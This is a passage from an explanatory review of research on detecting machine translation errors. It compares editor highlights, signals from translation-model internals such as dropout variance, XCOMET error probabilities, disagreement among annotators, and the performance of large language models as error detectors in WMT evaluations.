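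The automatic systems missed five or six of the 16 planted errors, and the researchers added the missing highlights by hand. The experiment therefore shows what highlights can do when they cover every critical error, which those from real detectors don't. It still supports the QE4PE result well, because differences between editors can't explain the experiment's own result as easily. It doesn't explain why editors in QE4PE's unsupervised condition fixed only 60% of the planted errors, even though every one was highlighted. Those editors had far more text to get through and may have stopped paying attention to the highlights.

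The translators' opinions again did not match what they did. Five of the eight felt the highlights made no difference to finding errors. Seven said the suggested corrections helped them find errors, and six thought the corrections made them faster, although their logged speed was no higher on average. Translators liked getting a suggested correction along with the highlight, but they did not fix more critical errors when they had one.

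Van Tellingen and colleagues also found that XCOMET's highlights matched human edits better than those derived from xTower's corrections, but translators preferred the xTower highlights. XCOMET sometimes marked single characters or fragments of words, which are hard to interpret. The translators' preference is more direct evidence than anything in QE4PE that translators can prefer less accurate highlights.

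There is less evidence on non-professionals. Van Tellingen and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues, who gave translation students quality ratings for whole sentences. The ratings made the students faster only on segments that were already good, and inaccurate highlighting confused them. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Smarter edits*, the Leiden project includes a study of student translators that makes the same comparison between plain text, highlights and suggested corrections.

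## Can a translation model's internals find its errors when annotators disagree?

QE4PE tested one internal signal, dropout variance, on one translation model. In their second 2025 paper, Sarti and colleagues compared ten such signals across three models and 12 translation directions. They also examined how much the results depend on whose corrections are used as the ground truth.

Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) found in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* that a translation model's own signals could rival strong supervised methods at predicting the quality of whole sentences, and left word-level prediction to future work. Dinh and Niehues (2023) proposed in *Perturbation-based QE* a word-level method for systems whose internals are inaccessible. The method alters the source sentence and checks which words of the translation change.

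### Models and labels

Sarti and colleagues used translations that people had already corrected or annotated. The WMT24 data come from the 2024 evaluation campaign of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Aya 23 is an open large language model with 35 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Translation model | Labels | Share of text labelled as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivEMT | mBART-50 | One set of edits | 34% |
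| WMT24 | Aya 23 | One set of ESA annotations | 5% |
| QE4PE | NLLB 3.3B | Six sets of edits | 17% |

The team used only the six QE4PE editors per language who had worked without highlights: the three who edited the texts beforehand and the three in the no-highlight condition. The other editors had seen highlights that may have influenced what they changed. Including them would have favoured whichever detector produced those highlights.

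The team made each model reproduce the exact translation that people had corrected, and recorded its signals for each token. A token counted as an error if an editor or annotator had marked or changed any character in it.

### Ten signals

Four of the signals come from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Two are surprisal and dropout variance, and a third is the average surprisal over the ten dropout runs. The fourth is entropy, which takes all the possible words into account:

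entropy = −Σ *p*(word) log₂ *p*(word)

Suppose the model gives its chosen word a probability of 0.5. If one alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If 50 alternatives have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 3.8 bits. Surprisal is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has no clear runner-up, which may be a sign of an error.

Three more signals use the logit lens. A translation model processes each word through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into probabilities. The logit lens applies that conversion to earlier layers, which gives the prediction the model would have made if it had stopped there. The team measured the surprisal of the eventual word at earlier layers. They also measured how far each layer's probabilities were from the final ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities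 are identical. The third signal was prediction depth, the first layer at which the eventual word is the most probable. A word that becomes the most probable only near the last layer was presumably a harder choice.

Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each word in the source and in the translation so far. Their entropy is high when the weights are spread evenly. The team tried both the average and the maximum entropy across the whole network. The tenth signal, BLOOD, was designed to detect inputs unlike the training data. It estimates how smoothly the network transforms its representation of the text from one layer to the next, on the theory that unfamiliar input makes the changes more abrupt.

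### Which signals worked

The table shows AP, averaged over languages and editors. Dashes mark methods that the team did not run on Aya 23.

| Method | DivEMT | WMT24 | QE4PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Average surprisal with dropout | 0.43 | – | 0.24 |
| Dropout variance | 0.47 | – | 0.26 |
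| Logit lens: surprisal | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Logit lens: divergence | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Logit lens: prediction depth | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Attention entropy, average | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Attention entropy, maximum | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| BLOOD | 0.34 | – | 0.17 |
| XCOMET-XXL, default | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| XCOMET-XXL, error probabilities | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Dropout variance is the best unsupervised method wherever the team could run it, and it beats XCOMET's default output. But signals from deeper inside the model add little. Attention and BLOOD perform at or near chance, and the logit lens does no better than ordinary surprisal, even though the team reports the best layer for two of the three logit lens measures.

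Entropy is almost as good as dropout variance on DivEMT and needs one run instead of ten. For Czech to Ukrainian, the only direction that doesn't start from English, it scores 0.20, just above the best version of XCOMET at 0.19.

Dropout variance also has a smaller advantage over surprisal than it seemed to have when the team chose it for QE4PE. In that comparison, dropout variance scored 0.23 on Italian and surprisal scored 0.10. Against the edits of individual Italian editors, they score 0.22 and 0.19. The earlier labels covered only words that at least two of three editors had changed, but it isn't obvious why that should lower surprisal's score so much.

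### Getting more out of XCOMET

The last two rows of the table come from the same detector. By default, XCOMET gives each token one of its four labels. Sarti and colleagues instead added up the probabilities of the three error labels:

score = *p*(minor) + *p*(major) + *p*(critical)

In a hypothetical example, a token might have probabilities of 0.45 for OK, 0.30 for minor, 0.15 for major and 0.10 for critical. The token would go unmarked because OK is the most likely label, even though the three error probabilities add up to 0.55. Using the sum keeps that information and lets users choose their own cut-off.

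Default XCOMET misses most of the edited tokens in DivEMT's Italian texts. The smaller version finds 32% of them with 51% precision, and the larger one finds 26% with 60% precision.

Dropout variance has the opposite problem of marking too many words. Editors changed 25% of the tokens in these texts, and at the cut-off that gives the best F1, the method's precision is 34%. Its F1 of 0.46 implies a recall of around 70%, which means marking about half the text. Editors would not want that many highlights, so a good F1 here doesn't mean the setting is usable. Marking every word in DivEMT would give an F1 of about 0.50, higher than default XCOMET's 0.41 to 0.45.

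### Six editors, six corrections

The sentence about people who "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps shows how much competent editors can differ. All six Italian editors changed NLLB's literal *salto* (jump), but no two produced the same sentence. One replaced only that word, with *passaggio* (step). Another made the same replacement, removed the sense of obligation and changed the opening word. Three wrote that people do somersaults, do everything they can, or take "further and superfluous" steps. The sixth rewrote most of the sentence to say that the writer wonders why iPhone users go to such trouble.

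The table compares their changes with the scores from two detectors. None of the six changed the rest of the sentence.

| Word | Editors who changed it | XCOMET-XXL error probability | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quindi* (so) | 2 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| *perché* (why) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| *le* (the) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| *persone* (people) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| *devono* (must) | 5 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
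| *fare* (make) | 5 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| *un* (a) | 4 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| *salto* (jump) | 6 | 0.95 | 0.59 / 0.00 |
| *in* | 4 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| *più* (*in più*: extra) | 4 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

A detector that marks the whole phrase produces mostly false alarms when scored against the first editor, who changed only *salto*. The same marks are all correct when scored against the sixth editor, but they miss some of that editor's changes.

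*Salto* has two variance scores because NLLB splits it into *sal* and *to*. Once the model has produced *sal*, the ending is nearly certain, so its variance is zero. The evaluation counts this as one hit and one miss, whereas XCOMET treats the word as a single token. This may put dropout variance at a disadvantage. An easy way to check would be to give each word the highest score among its pieces.

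### Why one annotator isn't enough

The six Italian editors changed between 6% and 22% of the tokens, and the six Dutch editors between 7% and 34%. Every detector's AP rises and falls with these shares, as the Italian results show.

| Italian editor | Share changed | Dropout variance: AP | XCOMET-XXL, default: AP | XCOMET-XXL, probabilities: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
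| 2 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

Much of the variation in average precision (AP) between editors reflects how much text each one changed, because a random detector's AP equals the share of text changed. Dropout variance has an AP of 0.31 against editor 5's edits, which is 1.4 times the chance level, and only 0.12 against editor 3's, which is twice the chance level.

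Large differences between detectors persist when the editor changes. XCOMET's error probabilities, for example, have the highest AP in every row. Smaller differences may reverse, as when default XCOMET-XXL has a higher F1 than dropout variance with editor 1's labels (0.27 vs. 0.21) but a lower F1 with editor 5's (0.32 vs. 0.40). A researcher with labels from only one of these editors could therefore conclude that either detector is better, depending on the editor.

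To reduce this problem, Sarti and colleagues counted how many editors had changed each token and correlated the counts with the detectors' scores. The counts distinguish words that every editor changed from words that only one did. With one editor, the confidence intervals of the better methods largely overlapped. As the team added editors, all the correlations rose, but dropout variance improved faster than the other good methods and overtook default XCOMET.

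The team takes this as a sign that the model's uncertainty could help predict disagreement between people. This is plausible because a phrase with many acceptable translations could both make the model uncertain and divide editors. But the number of editors who changed a word doesn't measure disagreement. If all six changed it, they agree that it needed changing, and disagreement is greatest when three did. The correlation shows that dropout variance tends to be higher on words that more editors changed, which could mean that it detects clear errors better than debatable ones. Most words had few or no edits, so the two explanations are hard to separate in these data. A direct test would check whether variance peaks on the words that split the editors evenly.

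Part of the steeper rise may also come from the form of the scores, because default XCOMET's yes-or-no labels can't track a count from zero to six as closely as a graded score can.

### Human-level detection?

Sarti and colleagues report that the best supervised scores on QE4PE are on par with average human agreement. They measured that agreement by treating each editor's changes as a detector's output and scoring them against the changes of each of the other five editors.

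| On QE4PE | AP | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average editor | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| XCOMET-XXL, error probabilities | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| XCOMET-XL, default | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Dropout variance | 0.26 | 0.34 |

XCOMET is ahead on AP, but AP favours graded scores. An editor either changes a word or doesn't, so all the unchanged words are tied and count as if in random order. For yes-or-no marks, AP works out as follows:

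AP = precision × recall + share of errors × (1 − recall)

With precision and recall both at 0.41 and 17% of the text changed, that gives about 0.27, close to the editors' score. A graded detector can score higher by ranking the remaining words well, which an editor cannot do.

The average editor has a higher F1 than the graded detectors, even though the team used the test labels to choose each detector's best cut-off. In real use, someone would have to set the cut-off beforehand, and the detector's score would probably be lower. In a like-for-like comparison of yes-or-no marks, people beat default XCOMET on both measures. The editors' F1 lead over XCOMET's error probabilities comes mostly from Italian (0.39 against 0.33) and is small in Dutch (0.43 against 0.42).

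In his dissertation summary, Sarti writes that dropout variance matches "state-of-the-art supervised approaches" and that calibration brings performance near the level of human agreement. Dropout variance matches XCOMET's default output, but not the improved version that the paper introduces. Calibration brings XCOMET near the level of human agreement, but not the unsupervised methods, which the paper describes as generally lagging behind.

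### Costs and recommendations

Sarti and colleagues didn't test dropout variance on Aya 23, because the model has no dropout layers and the ten runs would have taken too much computing power. The lack of dropout layers is the more serious obstacle, because more hardware wouldn't solve it. Dropout variance, the team's best unsupervised method, is therefore unavailable on the study's only large language model, which they included because such models have become popular for translation.

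Sarti and colleagues recommend that future evaluations use several annotators per text, set each detector's cut-off on a separate sample of similar text, and report how precision and recall change with the cut-off. For editing tools, they suggest showing graded confidence instead of fixed categories. This is easy to do with either detector, but, as with Shenoy's shaded highlights, editors' approval alone wouldn't show that the grading helps.

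### Large language models as detectors

Current work on error detection relies mostly on large language models that read the source and the translation, rather than on the internals of the model that translated. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that every team in the 2025 error-marking task used such a model. The best entry by the main measure was GemSpanEval, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) built by training Google's open model Gemma 3 on past error annotations, as described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. Its average F1 over 16 language pairs was 13.5%, barely above XCOMET-XXL's 12.6%, though XCOMET had human reference translations for most pairs.

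A second round of human annotations scored far higher, with a reported average of 47.5% over 14 language pairs. But the 14 individual scores that Lavie and colleagues list average 40.0%, ranging from 12% for English–Japanese to 93% for English–Maasai. Maasai translations were often wrong from start to finish, which makes it easy to agree on where the errors are. For English–Italian, the human annotations scored 31% and the best of the main entries scored 12%.

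These rankings depend heavily on the scoring method. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, showed that WMT's character-based F1 gives long errors more weight than short ones, although annotators grade severity regardless of length. Averaging scores by segment favors detectors that mark very little, because they get full credit for the many segments that contain no errors. One entry came last of 13 with all errors pooled but first with scores averaged by segment.

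Perrella and colleagues prefer a method that matches each predicted error with at most one human error, gives partial credit for overlap, and pools the results. On the two language pairs with MQM annotations, the open model Qwen3 235B scored highest by this measure, with an F1 of 22.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19.9% and XCOMET-XXL 18.3%. The researchers prompted Qwen and Claude without training them on marked errors, so the expensive annotation that XCOMET needs no longer gives it a clear advantage.

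They also point out that the same person may have annotated some WMT25 translations twice, which would inflate the human score. To avoid this, they used older test sets in which three different people had annotated each translation. They treated one person's marks as correct, and the table shows the F1 of the other two and of the best language model.

| Test set | Human 1 | Human 2 | Best language model |
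|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 43.6% | 41.3% | 31.1% (Claude) |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5% | 30.0% | 29.9% (Qwen) |
| English–German, 2023 | 36.7% | 38.2% | 32.4% (Claude) |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8% | 42.1% | 40.0% (Claude) |

People clearly score higher than the models for German, while for Chinese the models match at least one of the two annotators. The models may have seen some of these public test sets in training, which would have inflated their scores. Even the human scores are below 45%, so a detector that matched people would still disagree with any given annotator most of the time.

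It is still unclear how dropout variance compares with the language models. Dropout variance could not have competed on the full WMT25 task, which covered around 20 translation systems per language pair, including commercial services with closed internals. WMT (2026) has since adopted Perrella and colleagues' scoring method for its next campaign, with major errors counting four times as much as minor ones. The planned baselines include XCOMET and newer language models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, which the human comparisons above do not cover.
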